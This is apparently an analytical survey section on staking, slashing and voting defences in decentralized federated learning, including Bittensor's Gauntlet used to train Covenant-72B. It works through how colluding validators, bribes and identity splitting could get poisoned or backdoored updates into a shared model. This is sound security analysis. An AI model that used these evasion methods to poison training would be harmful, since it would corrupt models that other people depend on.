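The result for nine attacking validators is less impressive than their 45% share of the network suggests, because the ledger contained direct proof against them. Their votes did not follow from the test results they had published or from the lengths on the ledger. Anyone could detect this by recalculating the correct votes, regardless of the number of attackers.

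A more careful attacker would publish a false result that matches its vote. It can't lie about the lengths, because every worker's four lengths are public. But the direction test uses full updates that only the assigned validators have. A validator could report a cosine of −0.5 instead of +0.5 and vote to reject, and nothing on the ledger would contradict it.

In PoCQ, a worker whose update the committee has rejected can challenge a validator's vote against it. The validator must then reveal its own update and those of the other workers it used for comparison. The hashes prevent it from substituting different updates, so anyone can recalculate the cosine. If the validator published a false value or refuses to answer, the network removes it permanently.

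This should deter most false rejections, but a challenge exposes the updates of uninvolved workers, and updates can reveal training data. Challenging is also risky for the rejected worker. It can't tell whether the published cosine is false because it hasn't seen the other updates, and it loses reputation if the challenge fails. A hospital with unusual patients might well have a truly negative cosine, so it may prefer not to challenge.

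The last row of the table shows that removing dishonest validators isn't always enough. PoCQ removed all six but did not detect the four workers using the Fang attack. Their share rose from 4 of 20 participants to 4 of 14. PoCQ then suspended four honest participants, which left four attackers among the ten still active. With four Fang attackers and no dishonest validators from the start, accuracy was 76.4%.

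The six validators therefore helped the attack even though PoCQ caught all of them. An attacker could deliberately sacrifice some identities to increase the share of the rest. Losing six participants can't by itself explain the fall in accuracy, since accuracy was still 75.8% after PoCQ had removed nine.

### Validators who approve an accomplice's update

Good-mouthing is harder to expose. Suppose a worker reverses its update. Reversal does not change the update's length, so the update passes the length test without any validator lying. Its true cosine with the other updates is −0.6, but three colluders on its committee of five report +0.5 and vote to accept. If all five validators have the same reputation, the update enters the model.

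Under PoCQ's rules, only a rejected worker may start a challenge, and only about its own update. If the accomplice's update is accepted, nobody can challenge the votes that approved it. If the honest validators win the vote and the update is rejected, the accomplice may start a challenge but will not use it against its own helpers. A validator that falsely approves the update based on the direction test is therefore safe from a challenge in both cases.

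The two honest validators on the committee may notice that something is wrong, because they calculated strongly negative cosines for the same update. But each validator compares the update with a different group, so honest results can also differ, and the discrepancy doesn't prove that the others lied. Checking that requires the updates the colluders used, which only a challenge can force them to reveal.

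Colluding also does not lower a validator's reputation, because PoCQ bases reputation on a participant's own updates. A validator that trains honestly can approve every accomplice's update and keep a high reputation, which gives its false votes more weight. Abed and colleagues tested only false rejections, so their results do not show how PoCQ performs against false approvals.

To get a poisoned update accepted, colluders need a majority of the voting weight on the committee that judges it. If nine of 20 participants collude and one of them sends a poisoned update, the other eight have a 34% chance of holding a majority on its committee of five, assuming equal reputations. But the previous block determines the committee, so the worker can look up its validators before deciding what to send. It can then attack only when most of them are accomplices and train honestly the rest of the time.

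With this method, even a small group can get poisoned updates accepted. If four participants collude, three of them are all on the committee voting on the fourth's update in about 1% of cases. Over 50 rounds, with any of the four as the sender, they can expect about two such opportunities. They may be able to create more when one of them leads a round. The leader assembles the round's block, which includes a timestamp, and could try several timestamps until the block's hash produces a favourable committee for the next round.

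Some changes would make false approvals riskier. The network could choose each committee with a random number that nobody knows until the workers have committed to their updates. This would stop workers from waiting for a friendly committee, although colluders would still get one by chance. The network could also let the other validators on the committee challenge an approval, or check a random sample of approvals. But every check would expose more updates, and malicious participants could start challenges just to create work. PoCQ currently avoids a flood of challenges because there can't be more challenges than rejections.

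## Stakes, rewards and slashing

Suspending a dishonest participant achieves little if it can register again under a new name. Requiring a stake makes each new identity cost money and gives its owner something to lose. This is meant to make attacks unprofitable, so that fewer participants attempt them. But slashing relies on the same checks and votes as the other defences, so an honest participant can lose part or all of its stake when they are wrong.

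### How large a stake has to be

Suppose an attack earns its sender a gain $G$ if it goes undetected, and the system detects it with probability $p$. An attacker that gets caught gains nothing and loses its stake $S$, so its average profit is $(1-p)G - pS$. The attack loses money only if

$$S > \frac{G(1-p)}{p}.$$

With $G = 10$ tokens and $p = 0.3$, the stake must exceed 10 × 0.7/0.3 = 23.3 tokens. If the attacker keeps its gain even when caught, for example because the poisoned update is already in the model, the stake must exceed $G/p$, which is 33.3 tokens.

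Honest workers pay for this too. If the check also rejects 10% of honest updates, an honest worker with a stake of 23.3 tokens loses 2.3 tokens a round on average. Taking part is worthwhile only if it earns more than that. The cost rises quickly as detection gets worse:

| Share of attacks detected | Stake needed | Honest worker's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.0 |
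| 30% | 23.3 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 90 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 190 | 19.0 |

On non-IID data, PoCQ rejected 5% of Min-Max updates and none of the LIE updates. If a contract slashed workers whose updates PoCQ rejected, it would need a stake of 190 tokens to deter Min-Max, and no stake would deter LIE.

An average loss of 2.3 tokens can also fall entirely on one hospital. If a check always rejects the cancer hospital and never rejects the other nine, its false positive rate is exactly 10%, but the cancer hospital loses 23.3 tokens every round while the others lose nothing. With non-IID data, the stake therefore penalizes a hospital for having unusual patients.

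Requiring a second, independent check before slashing reduces random mistakes. Together, the two checks catch 9% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of honest updates, so everyone has to stake 101 tokens, over four times as much as before. The average honest loss halves to 1.0 token. The cancer hospital is worse off, because the second check rejects its update for the same reason as the first, so it now loses 101 tokens a round.

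### How the scheme of Dong and colleagues moves the money

In the blockchain design by Dong and colleagues, validator $k$ votes to accept the new combined model if the model's score on the validator's own test data, $s_k^t$, satisfies

$$s_k^t \ge (1-\epsilon)\,s_k^{t-1}.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for normal fluctuations during training. Dong and colleagues set it to 0.05, so a validator that measured 0.80 in the previous round accepts anything at or above 0.76. They found that a much smaller tolerance slows training and a much larger one leaves most malicious clients in the system. The model changes only if more than half of the validators accept.

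The contract then settles two separate accounts:

- **Workers.** If the validators reject the combined model, every worker that submitted an update in that round pays a fixed stake into a pool. After the next accepted round, the workers of that round keep their stakes and divide the pool equally.
- **Validators.** Those who voted with the minority lose their stakes, and those who voted with the majority divide the money.

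A participant that cannot cover a stake loses whatever it has left, and the contract removes it permanently.

Suppose five workers and 45 validators each stake 8 tokens, and 30 validators vote to reject. The workers pay 40 tokens into the pool. The 15 validators who voted to accept lose 120 tokens in total, and the 30 who voted to reject get 4 each.

The contract slashes all five workers because the vote doesn't show whose update was harmful. The scheme can still separate honest from malicious workers over time, because malicious workers are in bad rounds more often. Suppose 20 of 50 clients are malicious and a round fails exactly when at least three of its five workers are malicious. A malicious worker then loses its stake in 51% of the rounds it joins, and an honest worker in 18%. Honest workers lose 35% of the slashed tokens. After the pool is paid out to the workers in accepted rounds,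 an honest worker with a stake of 32 tokens gains about 6 tokens per round it joins, on average, and a malicious one loses about 9.

Those are averages, and removal is permanent. An honest worker that starts with 64 tokens and stakes 32 each round has about a 3% chance of losing them all in its first two rounds. Dong and colleagues observed this problem in their simulations, and also found that larger stakes shortened the time honest workers stayed in the system when many clients were malicious.

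Joint slashing also gives an attacker a way to hurt others. If one worker can spoil a round by itself, it loses 8 tokens and costs the four honest workers 32 in total. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes this kind of behaviour among blockchain validators. The attacker accepts a loss to cut other participants' income until they leave. It may then earn more, because fewer participants share the rewards, or find it easier to take over the system.

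### What the experiments tested

Dong and colleagues simulated 50 clients that started with 64 tokens each. In every round, five randomly chosen clients trained and the other 45 voted. When malicious clients trained, they used wrong labels but kept their models close to the previous shared model.

The first task was to predict which borrowers would default, using data from the American lender Lending Club divided evenly and at random. The second was to recognise ten diseases in 60,000 chest X-rays, with non-IID data and a stake of 32 tokens. The table gives accuracy for the loans and mean AUC across the ten diseases for the X-rays. Without attackers, plain averaging scored 0.975 on the loans and 0.695 on the X-rays.

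| Malicious share | Loans: plain average | Loans: with stakes | X-rays: plain average | X-rays: with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

The scheme made little difference with 10% malicious clients and a large difference with 40%. At 40%, the undefended loan results had a standard deviation of 0.27 over the five runs, compared with 0.02 for the scheme. Dong and colleagues write that the scheme's advantage grew on the harder, non-IID task. Their results support this at malicious shares of 10% and 20%, but at 30% and 40% the advantage was larger on the loan task.

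In all these comparisons, malicious clients sent harmful updates but voted honestly. Dong and colleagues justify this with a theorem that dishonest voting is unprofitable. In a separate test where all workers were honest, dishonest voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. None of these experiments covers the obvious form of collusion, in which validators vote for an accomplice's poisoned update.

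The experiments also cannot show whether the prospect of a fine would change anyone's behaviour, because the simulated attackers attacked whenever the contract selected them, however much they had already lost. The stakes therefore worked as a slow way of expelling participants. Discarding a bad round protects the model even if nobody is fined, but Dong and colleagues did not test voting without stakes. The size of the stake barely affected the final accuracy on the loan data, which suggests that the votes provided much of the protection.

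The votes also missed many attacks. With few malicious workers, the validators accepted every round until about round 32, although 42% of rounds include at least one malicious worker when 10% of clients are malicious. Honest validators have no reason to reject a model that loses up to 5% of its score each round, and a backdoor can leave the score unchanged.

Moyeen and colleagues compared the scheme with their own defence, FedChallenger, on four image datasets. They used 100 clients, each holding only two classes. When 40% of clients replaced their parameters with random noise, the staking scheme was 9.5% more accurate than FedChallenger on pictures of clothing, 2.4% more accurate on handwritten letters and digits, and about 1% less accurate on CIFAR-10. When 40% flipped labels, it was less accurate than FedChallenger on all four datasets, by 3% to a little over 10%.

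However, Moyeen and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.5, ten times the value that Dong and colleagues chose. A validator then accepts any model that keeps at least half of its previous score. Random noise often lowers the score by more than half, but flipped labels may not, which could explain the difference between the two attacks.

### Does honest voting pay?

The theorem considers a group of malicious validators who all vote the same way. Let $r$ be their share of the validators and $\gamma$ the stake. If they are in the minority, each loses $\gamma$. If they have the majority, they divide the honest validators' stakes, and each gains $\gamma(1-r)/r$. Dong and colleagues treat every value of $r$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the average result of voting dishonestly is

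$$\int_0^{0.5} -\gamma\,dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\,dr = -0.5\gamma + 0.19\gamma = -0.31\gamma .$$

Dong and colleagues conclude that a rational malicious validator votes honestly, but their calculation has colluders vote dishonestly even when they are sure to lose. They also assume that colluders agree on their votes beforehand, which means the colluders can count how many of them are on the committee. If they vote dishonestly only when they have a majority and honestly otherwise, they lose nothing in the first half of the range. The first integral becomes zero and the average result is a gain of 0.19 stakes, so collusion is profitable under the theorem's own assumption about $r$.

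That assumption also conflicts with the paper's assumption that fewer than half of all clients are malicious. In the experiments, at most 20 of 50 clients were malicious, so colluders could make up at most 20 of the 45 validators. They would lose every vote, and each would lose its stake. The honest majority alone therefore makes dishonest voting unprofitable, without averaging over $r$.

It does so only because almost every client votes. With 24 malicious clients, still fewer than half, the colluders would have a majority of the 45 validators in 20% of rounds. With random committees of five, even 20 colluders would have a majority 31% of the time, as in the previous section. Having everyone vote avoids most of this risk but requires every client to test a model in every round.

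### Paying for agreement

The contract cannot check whether a validator was honest, so it pays validators for agreeing with the majority. A validator therefore earns the most by voting the way it expects the others to vote.

Suppose the cancer hospital is a validator and finds that a new model does much worse on its patients, but believes there is a 90% chance that the majority will accept the model. If it votes to reject, it expects to lose 90% of its stake, minus whatever it would gain if the majority rejects the model. A hospital that cares about its money therefore votes to accept. The other validators never learn that the model fails on cancer cases, which is the kind of evidence the vote was supposed to collect.

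A validator can also avoid the work of testing by accepting everything. If validators usually accept, this strategy rarely loses money. If everyone adopts it, nobody loses a stake and the vote no longer protects the model.

The idea goes back to the *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If people have to report a fact without consulting one another, the truth is often the easiest answer to agree on. SchellingCoin, a proposed scheme for recording facts about the world on a blockchain, would pay participants whose answers match the majority's. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) calls the scheme's basic assumption new and untested, and describes Andrew Miller's attack on the scheme.

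Suppose a voter gets $P$ for agreeing with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises $P + \varepsilon$, slightly more than the normal reward, to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the truth wins:

| | Majority votes for the truth | Majority votes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the truth | $P$ | 0 |
| Vote for the false answer | $P + \varepsilon$ | $P$ |

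Voters earn more from the false answer in both columns, so every voter who only wants money chooses it. The false answer then wins, and the attacker pays nothing. *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* notes that smart contracts make the attacker's promise credible, because the attacker can lock up the money in advance.

The same trick would work on the scheme of Dong and colleagues. With 45 validators and stakes of 8, an attacker could promise 16 tokens to anyone who votes for a poisoned model and ends up in the minority. The amounts below are one validator's profit, including the bribe:

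| Other validators who accept the poisoned model | Profit if it rejects | Profit if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 44 | 0 | +8 |
| 10 of 44 | +2.3 | +8 |
| 21 of 44 | +7 | +8 |
| 30 of 44 | −8 | +3.6 |
| 44 of 44 | −8 | 0 |

Accepting is better in every row. The two votes are worth the same only with exactly 22 accomplices. At most 22 validators can be in the minority, so the attacker must lock up 352 tokens, and gets them all back if the attack works. Commit and reveal doesn't prevent this, because validators can prove how they voted once the votes are public.

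The attack also undermines the assumption of an honest majority. Dong and colleagues assume that most clients are honest and that all clients try to maximise their gain. A bribe can make these assumptions conflict, because a client that follows the rules only for profit will break them if the bribe makes that more profitable.

Ordinary bribes are more expensive than a P + epsilon bribe, which costs the attacker money only when the attack fails. In an example from Ethereum Foundation (2016), the attacker has to pay 6 to move a two-player game to a different *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes paid to anyone who follows instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. Both kinds cost the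 attacker money when the attack succeeds.

One defense against bribery is to pay voters in a token that loses its value if the vote turns out to be corrupt. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a forum post, mentions this remedy but argues that the scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery even without it, possibly because people who would lose from a false result can outbid the briber.

The prospect of a token losing value after an attack is a weak deterrent when many people each hold a little of it. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that an attacker can structure a bribe so that each small miner on a blockchain hardly affects the outcome and other people bear most of the damage. Suppose a successful attack would cost 45 equal holders 900 tokens in total, or 20 each. If one holder's vote changes the chance of success by only 5 percentage points,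 accepting the bribe costs that holder one token on average, so a bribe slightly above one token is enough.

### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that also compare participants' answers but are designed not to reward uninformative agreement. One version pays a validator for agreeing with another on the same update, minus a deduction based on how often their votes agree on different updates.

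Suppose 80% of updates are good and two validators each judge an update correctly 90% of the time. Their votes on the same update agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each accepts 74% of all updates, so their votes on two unrelated updates agree with probability 0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 0.62. Their score is the difference, 0.20. If two validators accept everything, their votes always agree, on the same update or on different ones, so they score zero. Validators are therefore better off testing if the payment covers the cost of the test.

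This doesn't solve collusion. If two colluders base every vote on whether the last digit of the update's hash is odd or even, their votes always match on the same update and match half the time on different updates. They score 0.50, more than the honest validators. Bribery also works, because the attacker can offer validators more than they lose under the payment rule.

Peer prediction also assumes that the validators' tests give related results. If the cancer hospital's honest verdict is always the opposite of the others', its verdicts match theirs less often on the same update than on different updates. Its score is then negative, so this scheme also penalizes the hospital for having unusual patients.

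### DICE: checking calculations instead of opinions

If all the validators run the same test on the same data, honest ones should get the same result. Agreement shows that they ran the test correctly, and disagreement means that somebody did not. *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for fine-tuning models with hundreds of millions of parameters. A requester, such as a hospital that needs a diagnostic model, pays for the training and supplies the validation data.

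Verification works like this:

1. The contract splits the work into small tasks. A validator either tests one worker's update or combines two results that have already been checked.
2. Validators choose tasks at random and publish hashes of their results. They include their own addresses in the hashes, so nobody can copy a commitment.
3. If all the results for a task match, the contract provisionally accepts them. If they differ, it discards the task's result and anything calculated from it, and a randomly chosen committee votes on the correct result. Committees also vote on the final combined results.
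4. Validators reveal their full results, and the contract distributes the rewards.

A validator with a larger stake can have more votes on a committee. Each stake must be between 1 and 1.5 times a set minimum, and it stays locked until the validator has completed further tasks without being found malicious.

Validators might create conflicts deliberately to gain time, complete more tasks and earn more. For each result that a committee finds false, the contract therefore destroys part of the validator's stake:

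$$\text{penalty} = \text{base penalty} + \frac{\text{tasks affected by conflicts}}{\text{all tasks}} \times \text{validators' reward budget}.$$

In the experiments, the base penalty is 10 units and the reward budget is 100. If conflicts affect a tenth of the tasks, the penalty is 20 units, while the validators can earn at most 10 units from those tasks. By the deterrence condition, this penalty is enough to deter such false results if the system detects more than a third of them. The slashed money is destroyed, so no validator profits from getting a rival slashed, whereas the majority does under the rules of Dong and colleagues.

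The method requires honest validators' results to match exactly. Lin and colleagues propose storing results to as many as 18 decimal places, which makes them harder to guess. But different processors can round the same calculation differently. Two honest validators would then appear to disagree, and the one that lost the committee vote would pay a penalty. The rules therefore have to specify every detail of the calculation.

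Even an exact result has the usual weaknesses of a validation score. It can miss a backdoor, and it undervalues the cancer hospital if the requester's data contains few cancer cases.

### The collusion bound and the experiments

The security proof assumes that honest validators hold more than two-thirds of all stake. If colluders hold a share $m$ of the stake, a committee has $E$ votes on average, and a result needs more than $qE$ votes, then the probability that the colluders can pass a false result in one committee is at most

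$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{E\,(q-m)^2}{q+m}\right),$$

as long as $m$ is smaller than $q$. In the experiments, $E$ is 891 and $q$ is 0.472, so a result needs 421 votes. Colluders with a third of the stake would have 297 votes on average, and the bound is about 6 in 10 billion. With 45% of the stake they would have 401 votes, and the bound is 0.63, which is almost no protection. Committees this large remove the element of luck from the small committees in the previous section, but they can't compensate for a large colluding stake.

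Committees see only some of the tasks. For the rest, the proof requires enough validators that at least one honest validator repeats each task. The target failure probability is one in a trillion per task, but Lin and colleagues used one in a hundred in their experiments to limit costs. That still took 1,173 validators for 100 workers, and by their formula the original target would take 7,029. A round can have 597 tasks, so a 1% bound per task guarantees very little about a whole round, although the true risk may be much lower.

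Stakes this large are expensive. Under the experiments' settings, each validator deposits 8.91 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the validators share a total of one ether per round. After 100 rounds, the average validator would have earned about 0.085 ether, or 1% of its deposit. The experiments ran on a private test network, so they didn't test whether people would stake real money for this return.

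Lin and colleagues fine-tuned image models and biomedical language models on nine non-IID tasks. With honest participants on limited hardware, DICE kept 96.6% to 99.8% of the performance of an ideal system in which everyone could run the full model. It also reduced the number of models that a validator had to load by about a factor of ten. In their comparison with earlier systems, 20% of workers and 20% of validators were malicious, and each randomly chose between poisoning and copying in every round. They report that DICE came close to ideal accuracy while using far fewer resources.

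By default, however, the experiments ran without destroying stakes, to keep each validator's share constant. Those runs therefore test the verification method without slashing. Colluders with 20% of the stake would also have only about 178 of the 421 votes they need, so the comparison is far from the conditions under which the bound fails.

### FLAI's staking rules

*FLAI Protocol* (Yune and Balan, 2026) uses secure hardware to calculate scores and combine updates, so that the machine's owner cannot alter the results. Workers' payments depend on scores from a small, changing group of neighbours, the number of examples, punctuality, reputation and the share of all classes that their data covers. A worker that submits invalid inputs forfeits its reward, and the contract slashes participants who seem to be raising one another's scores. Stakes, or proof of other resources, are meant to deter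 Sybil attacks.

Yune and Balan do not give the size of the stake or the probability of detecting collusion, so readers can't check whether the deterrence condition holds. They report that ten colluding nodes gained at most 7%. If that gain is 7 tokens on a reward of 100 and the system detects 30% of collusion cases, each stake must exceed 16.3 tokens. The detection rule flags correlated scores, but hospitals with similar patients may honestly rate one another highly, so slashing on that evidence alone could punish them.

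The reward formula can also penalise unusual data without slashing. It multiplies the other factors by the share of classes a worker has. A hospital that treats only lung cancer has one of the two diseases in the running example, so it gets half the score of an otherwise identical hospital with both, and its updates get half the weight in the model. Yune and Balan acknowledge that fairness suffers when workers' classes do not overlap.

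### Gains outside the system

Designers set the rewards, so they can estimate how much an attacker could earn from them, but they usually can't estimate how much a poisoned model is worth to somebody else. For example, a competitor may want the project to fail, or a fraudster may want a bank's model to approve certain loan applications.

Suppose a backdoor in the loan model is worth a million tokens to the fraudster. With a 30% chance of detection, the stake would have to exceed 2.3 million tokens to deter the attack. At a false positive rate of 10%, each honest bank would then lose about 233,000 tokens a round on average. If the validators' tests can't detect the backdoor at all, no stake is high enough.

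A bank may discover the backdoor only months later, when fraudulent loans begin to default. By then, the contract can slash the attacker only if the stake is still locked and the ledger shows which worker was responsible. A longer lock leaves more time to discover an attack, but it also ties up honest workers' money.

### When a few participants hold most of the stake

Stakes make extra identities expensive, but they give wealthy participants more power. Limits on individual stakes do not prevent this. A person who wants ten times the minimum stake in DICE can register ten validators. If honest validators have staked 10,000 tokens, an attacker needs 5,000 tokens to hold a third of the total stake, at which point DICE's guarantee no longer applies, and slightly more than 10,000 to hold a majority.

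Attackers lose their stake only if it is slashed, and attackers with a majority can prevent that. Buterin (2015) points out in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that an attack on a blockchain costs nothing once the attacker is large enough to succeed. Under the rules of Dong and colleagues, an attack can even be profitable. If 45 validators each stake 8 tokens and 27 of them collude, the 27 can outvote the other 18 and split their 144 tokens, earning about 5.3 each. The honest validators eventually run out of tokens, and the contract removes them.

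Stake can become concentrated without an attack. If rewards are proportional to stake, everyone's share stays the same as long as all participants reinvest their rewards and have no costs. But testing a model costs about the same for a small holder as for a large one. Suppose a round pays 1% of the stake and the test costs 5 tokens. A validator with 10,000 tokens gains 95, one with 600 gains 1, and one with 400 loses 1 and has a reason to leave. The next section gives measurements of stake concentration on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for machine-learning work.

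Spreading the stake more widely makes it harder for a few holders to collude but, by Newman's argument, it may also make a majority cheaper to bribe. Each of a thousand small holders could reasonably assume that their own vote makes no difference, whereas each of ten large holders would consider what a failed model would do to their investment.

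## Open training of language models with paid participants

Most of the schemes so far have run only in simulations or on test networks. On Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency (TAO), strangers have earned real money by training language models together. The network consists of *subnets*, separate markets that each pay for one kind of work. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the scoring system used in two of these training runs.

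Anyone can register for Gauntlet, with any hardware, and nobody checks who they are. Unlike the hospitals' records, the training data is public text, so a validator can tell each worker which part to train on and then test whether the worker did.

### How Gauntlet scores a worker

Each round goes as follows:

1. Every worker receives its own portion of the data. It must train on this portion but may add more data or change the training settings. It uploads its update during a short window at the end of the round.
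2. The validator runs fast checks on many workers, looking for late, missing or badly formatted updates and for workers whose copy of the model is out of date.
3. It picks a few workers at random (five in the first run) and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss on random training data.
4. It repeats the measurement on the data assigned to that worker and compares the two results.
5. It ranks the selected workers by their results on the random data and adjusts their long-term ratings.
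6. It multiplies each worker's rating by its record on the assigned data, and sets rewards in proportion to the square of the resulting score.
7. The updates of the 15 workers with the highest scores enter the next model with equal weight.

The loss score $s_p(D)$ is the drop in loss on a data sample $D$ after a trial step with worker $p$'s update. The trial step is smaller than a training step because one worker's update is noisier than an average of 15. Lidin and colleagues found that larger trial steps gave more negative scores and less consistent rankings.

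The comparison in step 4 is meant to expose free-riders. If a worker trained on its assigned data $D_p$, its update should help more there than on random data. The validator keeps a moving average of the outcomes:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(s_p(D_p) - s_p(D_{\text{rand}})\big).$$

A worker whose update helps more on its own data in 90% of comparisons averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a worker copies someone else's update, that update should help more on the copier's own data in only about half the comparisons, which keeps the copier's average, and therefore its score, near zero. ACE, an attack in which a worker predicts the next combined update without training, should fail for the same reason.

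However, the formula uses only which of the two numbers is larger. A worker could copy a good update, train briefly on a little of its assigned data and add the result. If that is enough to turn most comparisons in its favor, the worker passes after doing a fraction of the work.

*OpenSkill*, the rating system in step 5, comes from multiplayer games. Each player has an estimated skill and an uncertainty, and both change after every match according to the finishing order. By default, newcomers start with a skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. If one newcomer beats another, their skills move to 27.6 and 22.4. If both players were still at 25 but their uncertainty had fallen to 2, the same result would move each skill by only 0.3.

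Lidin and colleagues chose rankings because loss scores vary greatly from one round to the next, even when a worker does nothing differently, while the relative order within a round is more stable. But a ranking doesn't show how bad the worst update was. A poisoned update that would wreck the model ranks last, as would an honest update only slightly worse than four other honest ones.

The fast checks require less computation. Each time a worker fails one, the validator multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it from 0.8 to 0.19. If $\mu_p is negative, however, the penalty brings it closer to zero and raises the worker's score. To find out-of-date models, the validator asks each worker for two values from every parameter matrix or vector and calculates their average distance from its own, in units of the learning rate. Every round moves each parameter up or down by exactly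 the learning rate, so the distance limit of 3 corresponds to about three missed rounds.

### Squared rewards and split machines

Let $S_p$ be a worker's score, that is, $\mu_p$ times its rating. Its share of the rewards is

$$x_p = \frac{(S_p - S_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (S_k - S_{\min})^2},$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the lowest score in the network. Lidin and colleagues square the scores so that somebody with ten processors will run them as one strong worker instead of ten weak ones.

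Suppose nine other workers each score 10 points above the lowest score. The table shows the total share of a tenth participant that either keeps its machine whole or splits it:

| Case | Whole machine | Split machine |
|---|---|---|
| Scores not squared; 10 points whole, 1 point for each of ten parts | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Scores squared; 10 points whole, 1 point for each of ten parts | 10.0% | 1.1% |
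| Scores squared; 12 points whole, 10 points for each of two parts | 13.8% | 18.2% |

Squaring works in the second row because the score is proportional to the hardware. In the third row, doubling the hardware raises the score by only 20%, so splitting earns more. In general, splitting a machine in two earns more whenever the whole machine scores less than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as much as each half. This could well happen with ratings based on rank, because more hardware does little to raise the rating of a worker that already wins most of its matches.

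Splitting is also profitable if the identities can share their work. Suppose all ten processors together produce one strong update, and each identity adds just enough training on its own assigned data to pass the comparison. If each identity then scores 10 points, they collect 1,000/1,900, or 53%, of the rewards.

Subtracting the lowest score also lets a worker increase its share by registering a second identity that scores worse. If a worker scores 30 and the other nine score 40, the worker earns nothing. If it adds an identity that scores zero, its own share rises to 900/15,300, or 5.9%. This gains little in a network that already contains workers with very low scores.

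An attacker who wants to influence the model has a different reason to split into several identities. All 15 selected workers have equal weight, regardless of their scores, so a single worker with an excellent score controls only a fifteenth of the update, while eight identities that score just high enough to be selected control more than half.

### The two training runs

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. Lidin and colleagues compared it with ordinary centralised training over the same number of rounds. On three standard benchmarks, the open run matched the centralised one on HellaSwag (both 51.0%), scored slightly lower on PIQA (71.4% against 71.9%) and slightly higher on ARC-Easy (59.2% against 58.9%).

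During its first half, the open run learned faster than the centralised run. The paper interprets this as a sign that the rewards led workers to process more data or tune their settings. Nobody could measure how much data the workers used, but the estimate is 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), against 120 billion for the centralised run. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about efficiency per token.

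In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with the hardware could join, but each worker was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Workers trained for about 20 minutes per round and then spent 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round. Up to 20 could contribute to the model in a round, and an average of 16.9 did.

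At least 70 identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because identities can change owners. But one person can hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

The table compares the model's accuracy, in per cent, with that of two models trained in ordinary data centres. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and K2, which has 65 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion.

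| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 |

Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven benchmarks. Its lead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, came from the last 14 billion tokens of training, a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics; before that phase it scored 62.5%. The models also trained on different data, so the table shows that open training can produce a model of roughly this quality, but not how much open training itself raised or lowered the scores.

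### What a successful run proves about robustness

Neither paper reports a controlled attack. For the first run, Lidin and colleagues simulated one worker that processed twice the usual amount of data and one that was three rounds behind, but neither tried to damage the model or plant a backdoor. The ratings quickly separated both from a normal worker. Lidin and colleagues also write that giving all updates equal length greatly reduced the impact of faulty or malicious workers in practice, but they give no figures.

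In the Covenant-72B run, about 7.5 submissions per round did not enter the model. Some failed a check, some looked copied or of low quality, and some may simply have ranked too low. Nobody knows which workers were malicious, so the detection rate, false positive rate and precision cannot be calculated from these figures.

The model's good final scores show that Gauntlet coped with its participants, including workers who dropped out or made mistakes. This is meaningful evidence because the payments gave participants a reason to look for loopholes. But participants who wanted money had little to gain from ruining the model, and free-riding seldom lowers accuracy much. The scores also don't measure whether the model has backdoors.

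The runs can't settle the non-IID question either. Lidin and colleagues assume that every worker trains on an IID sample, which the validator can arrange because it hands out the data. A hospital's records are private, so a validator couldn't assign them and could test updates only on its own data. If that data matched the ten hospitals' combined data, the cancer hospital's update would get the only negative score, as calculated earlier. The hospital would finish last in every match, and its rating would keep falling.

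### Where trust remains

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a worker can send a harmful update before the validator has lowered its score. If 25 workers take part and the validator evaluates five per round, a worker in the top 15 that turns malicious waits five rounds on average for its next evaluation. Even finishing last in that evaluation barely lowers a well-established rating. The fast checks cover all of the top 15 in every round, but a poisoned update can pass them if it arrives on time, in the right format and from an up-to-date model.

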